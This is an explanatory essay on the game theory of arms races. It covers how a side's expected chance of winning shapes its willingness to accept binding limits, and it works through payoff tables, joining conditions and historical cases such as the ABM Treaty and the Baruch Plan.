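# Arms-race game theory: how the expected chance of winning changes the incentive to accept binding limits

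## Races, binding limits and the chance of winning

An arms race is a contest in which two rivals build up their weapons in response to each other. Rivals have often tried to stop or slow such contests by agreeing on limits, such as how many battleships each may have or what kinds of missile it may deploy. A government's view of a proposed limit depends on what it expects to happen without one, and therefore on how likely it thinks it is to win. A side sure of winning will refuse some limits that a side sure of losing will accept, but the reverse can happen when a limit would freeze a lead in place. Most of the work on the problem uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

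### What makes a competition a race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. To count, a state must set its goals relative to another's forces, so Huntington excludes the United States Navy's expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently took no account of any other power. Britain sized its capital ships (the largest warships) by its rivals' fleets, but it sized its cruisers by what it believed the empire needed, an approach that would produce no arms races if every state followed it.

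Most arms races over numbers have no set end point, and it is not obvious what winning one would mean. Huntington says a state wins when it reaches the distribution of power it wants, holds it, and its rival gives up. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, the French navy was about two-thirds as strong as the British. France then challenged that ratio, and the two countries raced from 1841 to 1865. Britain won by Huntington's definition, because the two navies then returned to the old ratio for another twenty years.

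The race to build the first atomic bomb was different because it had a definite end, a working weapon. The first country to build one would have something the others lacked altogether, and the United States did so in 1945. But being first in this way is worth most while no other country has the weapon, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By then the two countries were already in the open-ended nuclear competition that Huntington dates from 1946.

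A side's winning probability, p, is its own estimate of the chance that it wins if both sides race without limits. Depending on the sort of race, winning means either crossing the finish line first or ending up with the balance of forces the side wanted. The leader is the side more likely to win, and the laggard is the other side. The leader may have fewer weapons today, since a state with a smaller fleet but bigger shipyards may well be more likely to win.

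### Limits, and what makes them binding

The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* defines arms control as cooperation, by tacit or explicit agreement, that limits "the qualities, quantity, or use of weapons". A ceiling on battleships restricts quantity, a ban on a type of missile restricts quality, and a promise not to use poison gas restricts use. The choice of what to limit matters because a state under a ceiling on numbers can still replace old ships with better ones, which Huntington also counts as racing.

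States can limit their arms without a treaty. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, studied states that try to influence a rival through actions rather than diplomatic statements. They quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, under which the United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman silos under 20 metres of earth and mothball half its bombers. The Soviet Union would then have six weeks to do the same, and if it did, the United States would make the arrangement permanent.

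No court enforces such an arrangement, whether written or tacit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that because no institution can make and enforce international laws, a policy of cooperation that benefits a state if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Governments do sometimes bind themselves, however, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, described some of the ways. A government can announce an agreement publicly, so that breaking it becomes embarrassing. It can station troops on an ally's troubled frontier, where they serve as hostages to its promise. Firms do something similar when they buy specialised machinery that would be worthless if a contract collapsed. Oye notes that some of these devices are risky, because a state that makes itself less able to exploit others may also make itself easier to exploit.

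The most general reason for two states to keep to a limit is that they expect to deal with each other for years, so a state that breaks the limit now may lead its rival to abandon restraint later.

All of these change what a side would lose or gain by a breach. A binding limit is an agreed restraint that each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking. On this definition, a signature does not make a limit binding. A limit may also bind for ten years and then stop binding, even though its text is unchanged, because the stakes have changed or cheating has become harder to detect.

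A government must decide whether to join a binding limit and, if it joins, whether to keep it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that in almost every field states must settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and that the two problems affect each other. A government deciding whether to join compares the limit with an open race, but once it has joined, it compares staying in the limit with a sudden breach while the rival is still holding back. A state that is behind in the race may therefore be eager to join and later be strongly tempted to break out, while a leader may refuse a limit that it would have kept.

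### Three games

Game theorists usually simplify an arms race to two sides that each choose to restrain or to race, which gives four outcomes. In the tables below, each side ranks these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with side A's rank first in each cell. The numbers in the first two tables come from a 2023 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both end up with longer sentences than if they had stayed silent. With weapons in place of confessions:

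| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as an outcome where each side is making its best response to the other and so has no reason to change.

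The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag and will eat well if everyone holds his place, but if any one of them runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, both sides do best under mutual restraint, and neither wants to race if the other holds back. But a side that expects the other to race will race as well, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and doubt about the other side's restraint can lead to it. Jervis had this problem in mind when he wrote that states can end up worse off than necessary even if all of them want to preserve the status quo.

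Deadlock is the least well known of the three. The ranking here comes from Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a teaching page, with one added to every number to fit the scale.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both sides race, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both prefer an open race to a mutual limit, so neither has a reason to negotiate one.

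In every table, restraining alone is the worst outcome (1), and racing alone ranks above racing together. Only the rank of mutual restraint changes. It is first in the stag hunt, second in the prisoner's dilemma, and third in deadlock, below even mutual racing.

A player wants to join a binding limit if it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and wants to comply if it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. A player with stag-hunt preferences wants to join, and wants to comply as long as it trusts the other side. A player in a prisoner's dilemma wants to join and then cheat, which is why the literature on this game is largely about enforcement. A player in deadlock does not want to join.

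### How one side ends up in deadlock

The two sides may rank the outcomes differently, and may well do so if one has a lead. Under a limit, each side gets what the terms give it. In an open race, each side either wins the prize or is defeated, and pays for racing either way. Two rivals who start level face a prisoner's dilemma if both prefer the limit on offer to paying for an even gamble, but each would most like to race while the other holds back.

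Now suppose one of them pulls ahead while the terms on offer stay the same. Its gamble improves, and a simple inequality between p, the terms and the cost of racing gives the point at which it prefers the gamble to the limit. It still likes racing alone best and restraining alone least, but it now ranks mutual racing above mutual restraint, so it has the preferences of a player in deadlock. The gamble gets worse for the laggard, which wants a limit even more and stays in the prisoner's dilemma. In the rank numbers of the tables, mutual restraint is now worth 2 to the leader and 3 to the laggard, and mutual racing is worth 3 to the leader and 2 to the laggard.

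One such player is enough to block an agreement. Oye argues more generally that if even one side prefers mutual racing, "policy coordination" cannot benefit both sides. Better inspection would not help, because it addresses the temptation to break a limit, and this leader does not want to enter one. Different terms might help, particularly ones that let the leader keep some of its lead, because the limit would then also become worth more to it as the lead grows.

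The disarmament talks of 1955 may be a case of one-sided deadlock. By May the Soviet Union and the Western powers were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks still failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concluded from declassified American documents that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time. He also notes that the nuclear balance then heavily favoured the United States and its allies. That fits the argument about leads but does not establish it, because Evangelista emphasises domestic pressure for arming, which can lead a government to reject a limit whatever it thinks of its chances of winning.

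A lead can also grow so large that the race stops by itself. Downs and Rocke remark in a note that an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone. A side with almost no chance of winning may lose that preference if competing is very expensive. It then drops out, and the leader has the kind of victory Huntington described.

### How a symmetrical game became the usual model

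In the first formal models of arms races, states react but make no decisions. In Lewis Richardson's pair of equations from 1919, each state builds arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more its own population resists the expense. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) reports that theorists turned to the prisoner's dilemma after the Second World War, when game theory was newly available and a Soviet-American race was under way, and that from Glenn Snyder's work of 1971 onwards they used the repeated version of the game to represent the possibility of arms control.

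The prisoner's dilemma became much more useful once theorists studied repeated play. Both sides are expected to race if they play only once, but when the game is repeated, a side that races now may forfeit the other's restraint for many rounds to come. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made tit-for-tat famous as a strategy for this game. A player using it starts with restraint and then copies the rival's last move. In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson applied this kind of reasoning to historical races that had not ended in war. They compared three ways of winding a race down (unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation) and asked how each would fare when intelligence is poor or governments misrepresent their intentions.

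The standard model leaves out who is ahead. In a symmetric game, "neither player has a privileged position", as the Stanford page puts it, so swapping the two players leaves the payoff table unchanged. Repetition makes this worse, because every round starts from the same table regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Oye called this condition "quite restrictive". He thought military budgets nearly met it, since one year's spending has little effect on the next year's choices, but that a surprise attack clearly did not. A race for a first bomb does not meet it either, because each month of work changes who is likely to win. The race also has a last round, after which the loser can no longer punish anyone by withholding restraint.

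The theorists of the 1980s knew that rivals can have different preferences. Downs and colleagues used the name of each game to describe one side's preferences, so a race could pair a state in deadlock with a state in a prisoner's dilemma. They set aside Chicken, the game in which mutual racing is the worst outcome, as too unstable to describe a long race. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, used Richardson's models to work out which of these games a given rivalry resembles. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, had earlier argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye drew a rule of thumb from Wagner's argument, that observers of a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

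Fearon's own model tries to restore the missing history by letting arms accumulate from one period to the next. In each period a state chooses whether to build another unit and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Two equal states then stop building, without going to war, once a one-unit lead would no longer be enough for a successful attack. If m is 2, they stop at two units each, because three units are too few to defeat two. If m is 3, they stop at one each.

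When one state can build faster than the other, but not so much faster that it would attack at once, both may build steadily at first. At some stage, though, each has to leave the other unsure whether it will build again, and from then on there is some chance of war. If the race ends without war, the faster builder ends up with the stronger force.

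## When a leader does better by joining a limit

A leader that refuses one limit may accept another. Rank numbers cannot show which, because they give only the order of a side's preferences, not how far apart they are. Finding the terms a leader would accept requires putting a value on the race it would otherwise run.

### The joining condition

Let winning outright be worth 1 to a side and losing be worth 0. A side with winning probability p then expects p from the race on average, since p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. But racing costs money whether the side wins or loses, and this race cost is c. The race may also end in a war or an accident before anyone has won. Let r be the chance of such a shared disaster, and D the loss that each side then suffers. The race runs its course with probability 1 − r, and from here on p means the chance of winning a race that does. Racing is therefore worth

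(1 − r)p − rD − c

to each side, with its own p. Everything is in units of the prize, so c is the cost of the race as a fraction of what winning is worth. The same shipbuilding budget is a large c in a quarrel over something minor and a tiny one if the state thinks its survival is at stake.

In a race with r = 0.1, D = 1 and c = 0.05, the chance of disaster is one in ten, disaster is as bad as victory is good, and racing uses up a twentieth of the prize. (These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any actual race.) Racing is worth 0.9p − 0.15. Barring disaster, a side with an even chance of winning has p = 0.5 and an expected value of 0.30, while a side that is certain to win has p = 1 and an expected value of only 0.75.

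A limit gives the leader an agreement share x and leaves the laggard 1 − x. The size of x depends on what the limit does to the lead, but whatever its size, the leader joins if

x ≥ (1 − r)p − rD − c

and the laggard, whose chance of winning is 1 − p if the two sides agree about the odds, joins if

1 − x ≥ (1 − r)(1 − p) − rD − c.

The first joining condition gives the smallest x that the leader will accept. The second, rearranged, gives the largest x that the laggard will concede, (1 − r)p + r + rD + c. Both will join for any x between these two values.

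| Leader's p | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Acceptable range for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.66 to 1 |

In the first three rows, both sides prefer an equal split (x = 0.5) to racing. At p = 0.8 the leader refuses it, because half the prize is less than the 0.57 it expects from racing. The leader's expected payoff from racing, 0.9p − 0.15, reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.72. Just above that point, the leader is in deadlock if an equal split is the only limit on offer, but it would sign a limit worth 0.6.

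### Why the range moves but stays open

Subtracting the bottom of the range from the top gives its width:

r + 2rD + 2c

which is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.40 in the example. Winning probability has dropped out. The width is the total that the two sides throw away by racing: with probability r nobody gets the prize and both suffer D, and both pay c in any case. The odds decide who would probably have won the prize, which has no bearing on how much the contest wastes.

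A better chance of winning therefore raises the minimum share the leader will accept, but a deal remains possible. A share equal to the leader's chance of winning, x = p, is always acceptable to both sides. A leader with a 0.8 chance that receives a limit worth 0.8 is better off by 0.23 than if it had raced, and the laggard, with 0.2, is better off by 0.17. The leader gains more because a disaster would probably deprive it of a victory, whereas the laggard was unlikely to win anyway.

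The waste, r, strongly affects how much a leader can concede. If r were zero in the example, the range would be 0.10 wide, and a leader would refuse an equal split once its p passed 0.55. If r were 0.2, the range would be 0.70 wide before removing shares above 1, and a leader would refuse an equal split only once its p passed about 0.94. If r were 0.225, even a leader that was certain to win would be barely willing to accept half.

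The joining conditions apply only while both sides would race, and in the last row of the table the laggard might not. Above a p of about 0.83, the laggard expects to lose more than it gains by racing, so it would concede the entire prize to avoid a race. The range stops at x = 1 because there is nothing more to concede. But the laggard may simply give up if it would lose nothing beyond the prize by doing so. A leader that expects this can expect to win without a race, an outcome worth nearly 1, and hardly any limit can match that.

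### Fearon's argument about war

This reasoning rests on an argument about war in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist explanations for war*. Two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory. State A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs states A and B c_A and c_B respectively. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such divisions always exist because both costs are positive.

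He illustrates this with two people who can agree on how to divide $100, or can each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. This is almost the same as the acceptable range above at p = 0.5, although most of the cost in that case comes from the risk of disaster.

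Fearon argued that war can be a worthwhile gamble for both sides and still be the wrong choice for both. He was responding to a common view among scholars of war that many wars happen because the leaders on both sides see war as a costly but worthwhile gamble. His point also applies to arms races. At even odds, racing in the example is worth 0.30 to each side, so each government could truthfully tell its parliament that it expected the programme to be worthwhile, but a limit that gave each of them 0.50 would be better.

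If Britain and France had foreseen that their naval race would end at the ratio it started from, they could have kept that ratio and avoided twenty-four years of competitive building.

Earlier theorists assumed that rational states could plausibly be in deadlock, with no bargain that both preferred to fighting. Fearon called this assumption incorrect. His argument is compatible with the deadlocked leader described earlier, which rejects particular terms but would accept others. Under his argument, an observer who attributes failed talks to one side being too strong to want a limit also has to explain why nobody offered that side a limit good enough for its strength.

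Fearon found two explanations for war that would hold for rational states. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal that both would like.

Lake and Wan (2025) contrast this approach with a traditional one, in which the winner of a war gains something of value and the loser gives it up. They say that the newer approach draws, without acknowledgment, on the economist Ronald Coase, who set out the conditions for efficient bargaining in 1960: a framework of legal liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. Under those conditions, the strength of each party's initial claim affects how they share the gains from a deal, but not whether they reach one. The probability of winning has much the same effect in the joining conditions. States are far from meeting Coase's conditions.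 They lack both full information and a court, and these two gaps correspond fairly closely to Fearon's two explanations.

### From a possible deal to an actual one

Fearon's result depends on the prize being divisible. If only a few settlements are possible, all of them may lie outside the range. He doubted that this was often the real obstacle, since states can even out a lopsided deal with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts that they might otherwise have fought over.

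Some arms limits are easy to divide. For example, two navies can agree on almost any ratio of ships. A ban on a whole class of weapon is harder to divide, because an equal ban leaves both sides with none and there is no ratio to adjust. If such a ban is worth 0.50 to a leader that expects 0.57 from racing, the laggard has to offer at least 0.07 of compensation in some other form. It could offer up to 0.47, since racing is worth only 0.03 to it. Fearon conceded that deals of this sort often seem impossible in practice. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. He remarks that doubtless no one thought of having the two candidates alternate.

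A wide range of acceptable limits also gives the parties more to bargain over. At p = 0.8, both would accept a limit worth anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95 to the leader, and within that range the laggard loses whatever the leader gains. In his 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement, Fearon pointed out that a long future helps states keep an agreement but also gives them more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. He suggested that this might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the usual theories of cooperation do. On that reading, the two powers could have been racing while they held out for better terms, even though both would have preferred several of the available deals to the race.

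So an open range does not predict that a particular treaty will be agreed. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) makes a related criticism of the theory of war, that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Gartzke compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The joining conditions are better for identifying offers that will fail, such as an equal split when the leader rates its chances of winning at 0.8.

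### How an arms limit differs from a peace settlement

In Fearon's model, states compare a settlement with war, which always brings losses. A government considering an arms limit compares it with more racing, which may seem to bring only small losses. Where governments think a race is safe, the range of deals both would accept may be only as wide as the money they would save by agreeing, and a modest lead is then enough to rule out an equal split.

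War is a third option. In his 2011 model of arming, Fearon found that two equal states may fight at the outset if they expect a long and costly build-up before either is safe. An expensive race therefore makes a limit more attractive than racing, but it can do the same for an early war, which the states may choose if they cannot agree on a limit.

The share x is also harder to determine than a share of territory. A peace settlement divides the thing in dispute, while an arms limit only restricts the means of pursuing the dispute. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models arms as a way to deter attack and take territory, but also to influence how states resolve a range of disputed issues. If that is right, a limit's value to a leader lies largely in the influence the leader will still have in later disputes, so two governments could agree on every number in a treaty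 and still disagree about x.

The terms of an arms limit also alter the balance of power. Some transfers of land do the same, though most don't greatly affect who would win the next war. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon uses the case to show how a small concession can fail when it makes the other side stronger in the next round of bargaining. The problem is acute in arms limits because the parties are giving up military strength itself.

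A limit may be easier to accept if arms are cut in small steps. In a note on the same problem, Fearon reports that war results only if even the smallest possible transfer of land changes the odds of winning by a jump, so the states cannot adjust them continuously. Scrapping ships a few at a time would come closer to continuous adjustment than giving up an entire class of weapon. Fearon proved his result for territory, though, so applying it to weapons is an extension.

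### A leader that dislikes risk

So far each side has treated a 50% chance of the whole prize as equal to a guaranteed half of it. Most people would rather have the guaranteed half, and governments may well feel the same about their security. Economists call this risk aversion and represent it with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the share grows.

For example, if a share s of the prize has utility √s, the whole prize still has utility 1 and no share has utility 0, but half the prize has utility of about 0.71. Without race costs or disasters, a side with probability p of winning has an expected utility of p from racing. A guaranteed share has the same utility if √s = p, or s = p². A side with an even chance of winning would therefore accept a guaranteed quarter of the prize instead of racing.

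The discount for risk is p − p², or p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.16 at p = 0.8 and to less than 0.05 at p = 0.95. A leader will therefore give up much more to remove the uncertainty when the race is close than when its lead is secure.

The laggard's discount is the same size, so risk aversion alone creates a range of mutually acceptable agreements 2p(1 − p) wide, which is 0.50 at even odds and 0.32 at p = 0.8. The width depends on p here, unlike in the earlier formula, which assumed that neither side minded risk. The range disappears only when the result is certain, but a secure lead leaves much less room for agreement than a contested one.

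Fearon's proof covers risk-averse states by subtracting the costs of fighting from expected utility, and the same method works here. With the example's costs restored, a risk-averse leader joins if √x is at least 0.9p − 0.15. At p = 0.8, it will accept any share above about 0.32, including the equal split that a risk-neutral leader refused. The highest p at which a leader accepts an equal split rises from 0.72 if it is risk-neutral to about 0.95 if it is risk-averse.

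How much of this applies to real governments depends on how they feel about losing. Fearon thought it plausible that leaders dislike gambles in which they might lose a war, since they usually want to keep their territory and power. He compared a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler and suggested Hitler as a possible exception. The assumption is less safe for a technology race in which coming second is no disaster and coming first brings glory. A government that sees half a victory as hardly a victory at all prefers to gamble.

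That attitude can eliminate the range. Suppose a share s is worth only s², so half the prize has a utility of a quarter. At even odds, each side expects 0.30 from racing and needs a share of about 0.55 to match it, but no limit can give both sides 0.55. At p = 0.8, the leader needs about 0.75 and the laggard about 0.17, so both accept a limit only if the leader's share falls in the narrow range between roughly 0.75 and 0.83. The contested race is now the hardest to settle, whereas it was the easiest between cautious governments, because each side has a real chance at the only outcome it values highly.

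### States that care about rank

The joining conditions assume that a side judges a limit by what it will get from it. Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for power and security, object that states also look at what their rivals will get. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state will turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more, since the partner could later use the difference against it. He expressed this as

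U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. With k = 0 the state cares only about its own gain.

Applying Grieco's formula to both the limit and the race in the example narrows the acceptable range to a width of 0.40/(1 + 2k). With k = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the range shrinks from 0.57–0.97 to 0.67–0.87. The leader's cut-off for an equal split falls from 0.72 to 0.61, so rivals who care about rank find it harder to agree on equal terms.

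The range narrows because both sides bear the waste of racing. A disaster in which each side loses the same D leaves the gap between them unchanged, and so does an equal race cost. A government that cared only about rank would have no reason to avoid either.

As k grows, the range shrinks towards its midpoint but never closes. At p = 0.8 the midpoint is a share of 0.77, which leaves the leader ahead by 0.54, exactly the average gap that the race would have produced. The Open University's *China and the USA* makes the general point that if states look only at relative capabilities, they will agree only to changes that keep their relative position. In the example, that position is the one they expect the race to lead to, which may differ from the one they hold today. The same course notes that even many realists do not think states care only about relative position. They expect this concern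 to be strongest towards a powerful and hostile rival, which describes most rivals in an arms race.

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, replies that the contrast between absolute and relative gains is confused, because dividing a good is always relative. Whatever one side gets, the other does not. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. India got less than it wanted, China kept what it had, and any goodwill that followed was an additional dividend. An arms limit also involves a division and a dividend. The leader's share x is relative, since the laggard gets 1 − x, and the dividend is the 0.40 that the sides no longer waste.

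Robert Powell replied in 1991 that Grieco was wrong to build the concern with rank into states' preferences. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but if a state can use force without suffering too much harm itself, one that gains more today can use its advantage against the other tomorrow. Each state then behaves as if it cared about rank. When using force would do the attacker too much harm, the same states stop worrying about the gap and cooperate. On this view, k changes with the military situation.

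Powell's version fits arms limits better because it includes the reason the gap is dangerous. It also shows why the same danger shouldn't be counted twice. If a leader has already lowered x because the limit would let its rival catch up and threaten it, the leader doesn't need to subtract a further penalty for the rival's gain.

Duncan Snidal showed that the concern with relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, because a state that deals with many others can gain slightly less than one partner and make up the difference with the rest. The concern matters most in a race between two powers, where any relative loss for one is a relative gain for its only rival.

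## Limits that preserve a lead and limits that remove it

In a real treaty, two governments agree on rules about ships, bombs or tests rather than on x itself, and x depends on how those rules affect the lead. A lead-preserving limit keeps the two sides' relative positions unchanged, while an equalising limit makes those positions equal. The leader in the running example, with a 0.8 chance of winning, would sign a lead-preserving limit and refuse an equalising one.

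### What each kind of limit is worth

A freeze holds both sides at their current strength. If it also fixes their chances of getting their way in later disputes, the leader's share, x, equals its probability of winning, p. A ratio lets the leader keep more than the laggard, but it can reduce the lead. If influence were proportional to naval strength, Britain's old advantage of three to two over France would give Britain a share of 0.60. An equal ceiling gives each side half.

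A total ban is also worth 0.50 to each side if both could rebuild equally fast. A leader that keeps its engineers and factories would probably win a race to rearm, which raises x. But x can fall below one half if the leader had relied on the banned weapon to offset the laggard's larger army.

In a handover, both sides transfer their weapons, or the plants that make them, to a joint body. x depends on who runs the body and where the plants are, since a government can seize anything on its own territory if the arrangement collapses.

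At p = 0.8, racing is worth 0.57 to the leader and 0.03 to the laggard, and the limits compare as follows:

| Limit | x | Leader's gain over racing | Laggard's gain over racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze that keeps the odds | 0.80 | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Ratio of three to two | 0.60 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
| Equal ceiling | 0.50 | −0.07 | +0.47 |
| Total ban, both able to rebuild equally fast | 0.50 | −0.07 | +0.47 |
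| Handover, plants shared equally | 0.50 | −0.07 | +0.47 |

The two gains in each row add up to 0.40, which is what the sides save by not racing.

The freeze in the first row sets x = p, the share that suits both sides whatever the odds. Compared with racing, the leader gains rp + rD + c and the laggard gains r(1 − p) + rD + c. Both gains are positive whenever racing has any cost. With the example's numbers, the leader gains 0.1p + 0.15 and the laggard gains 0.25 − 0.1p. The result requires both sides to expect their positions to stay the same. A laggard that expects to catch up would give up more by accepting the freeze than its current odds indicate.

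The wording of a limit can be a poor guide to whether it preserves a lead. If one side has fewer ships today but is expected to win the race because it has bigger shipyards, a freeze on ships removes its lead. A testing ban that applies equally to both sides can preserve a lead, because the side that learned more from its earlier tests stays ahead.

*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of what states want from arms talks, quotes a May 1969 memo in which Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that a missile agreement might preserve equality at worst and an American edge at best. The study also describes a quarrel within Nixon's administration over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down other missiles. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, believed that American electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviet one, and in March 1969 he proposed building a dozen sites.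 The Senate split evenly over the first phase, and only the vice-president's casting vote saved it. Laird then doubted that Congress would pay for the rest and began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would allow the United States.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle. By 1971 Laird was convinced that Congress would eventually fund four sites, so his department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed two each. The treaty did not restrict research short of testing, so the United States could still hope to stay ahead in the technology.

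The joining condition predicts Laird's changes of mind. His view of the technology stayed the same, but his estimate of what the United States would build without a treaty fell and then rose, and so did the share he demanded. A government's p depends on what its legislature will fund as well as what its engineers can do.

### Paying a leader to accept equality

The laggard could compensate the leader for the 0.07 it loses under an equal ceiling by offering a side payment, which is something outside the limit itself, such as money or territory. Or the two governments could settle the limit together with another dispute, on which the laggard would give way.

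Rivals have trouble trusting such offers. A leader that scraps its extra weapons cannot quickly get them back, while the laggard can stop paying at any time. The leader has also given up the superiority it might have used to enforce payment. If the leader puts the chance of being paid at 70%, a promise of 0.10 is worth 0.07 to it, which is just enough. At 35%, the laggard has to promise 0.20, and a bigger promise gives it more reason to default. Payment in advance shifts the risk to the laggard, because the leader may take the money and keep its weapons. The leader may also spend the payment on more arms.

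Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, considered trades of this kind over the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that in December 1944 he advised President Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as a more liberal Soviet government. In June 1945 he suggested that a settlement over Eastern Europe might serve instead. By September he had dropped the idea because he saw that the Soviet Union was unlikely to make these concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Stimson completely misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted when he proposed asking for liberalisation. Stalin probably valued his control at home more than anything the Americans were offering, in which case no trade on those terms could have worked.

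A concession is easier to trust if the other side can see it. In 1922 the United States, which had the stronger navy, pledged not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific so that Japan would accept a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. The pledge was easier for Japan to trust because fortresses are hard to build in secret.

Allies can offer each other incentives that rivals cannot. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how President Eisenhower agreed in 1958 to give Britain information on weapon design, partly to make sure that Britain would join a pause in nuclear testing. He could hardly have offered the Soviet Union the same information.

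### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. This offer needs explaining because, under the theory, a leader should refuse a limit that removes its lead.

The plan grew out of a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed handing control of all the raw materials for bombs and every dangerous plant to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the agreement broke down, those countries would be roughly balanced and x would be close to one half.

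Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June, made important changes. He wanted to abolish the Security Council's veto in atomic matters, punish violators swiftly (possibly by atomic attack), and survey Soviet resources as a first step. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, the United States would reduce its stockpile in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Americans would learn Soviet secrets early, give up little in return, and be able to abandon the process partway through with almost no loss.

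Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have lost its monopoly before anyone had tested whether the controls worked.

By joining Baruch's scheme, the Soviet Union would have risked a breakdown before the last stage. Suppose that completing the scheme would be worth 0.50 to each side, but that a breakdown halfway would return both to the race with the American chance of winning, p, raised from 0.8 to 0.9, because the United States would have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. Racing would then be worth −0.06 to the Soviet Union, compared with 0.03 if it had never joined. It would still do better by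 joining if it thought the chance of completion was above about one in six. If the two sides had started level and a breakdown lowered the Soviet chance of winning by the same 0.1, the chance of completion would have to be above about one in three.

Both figures would be easy to meet. If they are roughly right, the Soviet refusal suggests that Stalin thought the last stage was very unlikely to happen, or wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did with theirs.

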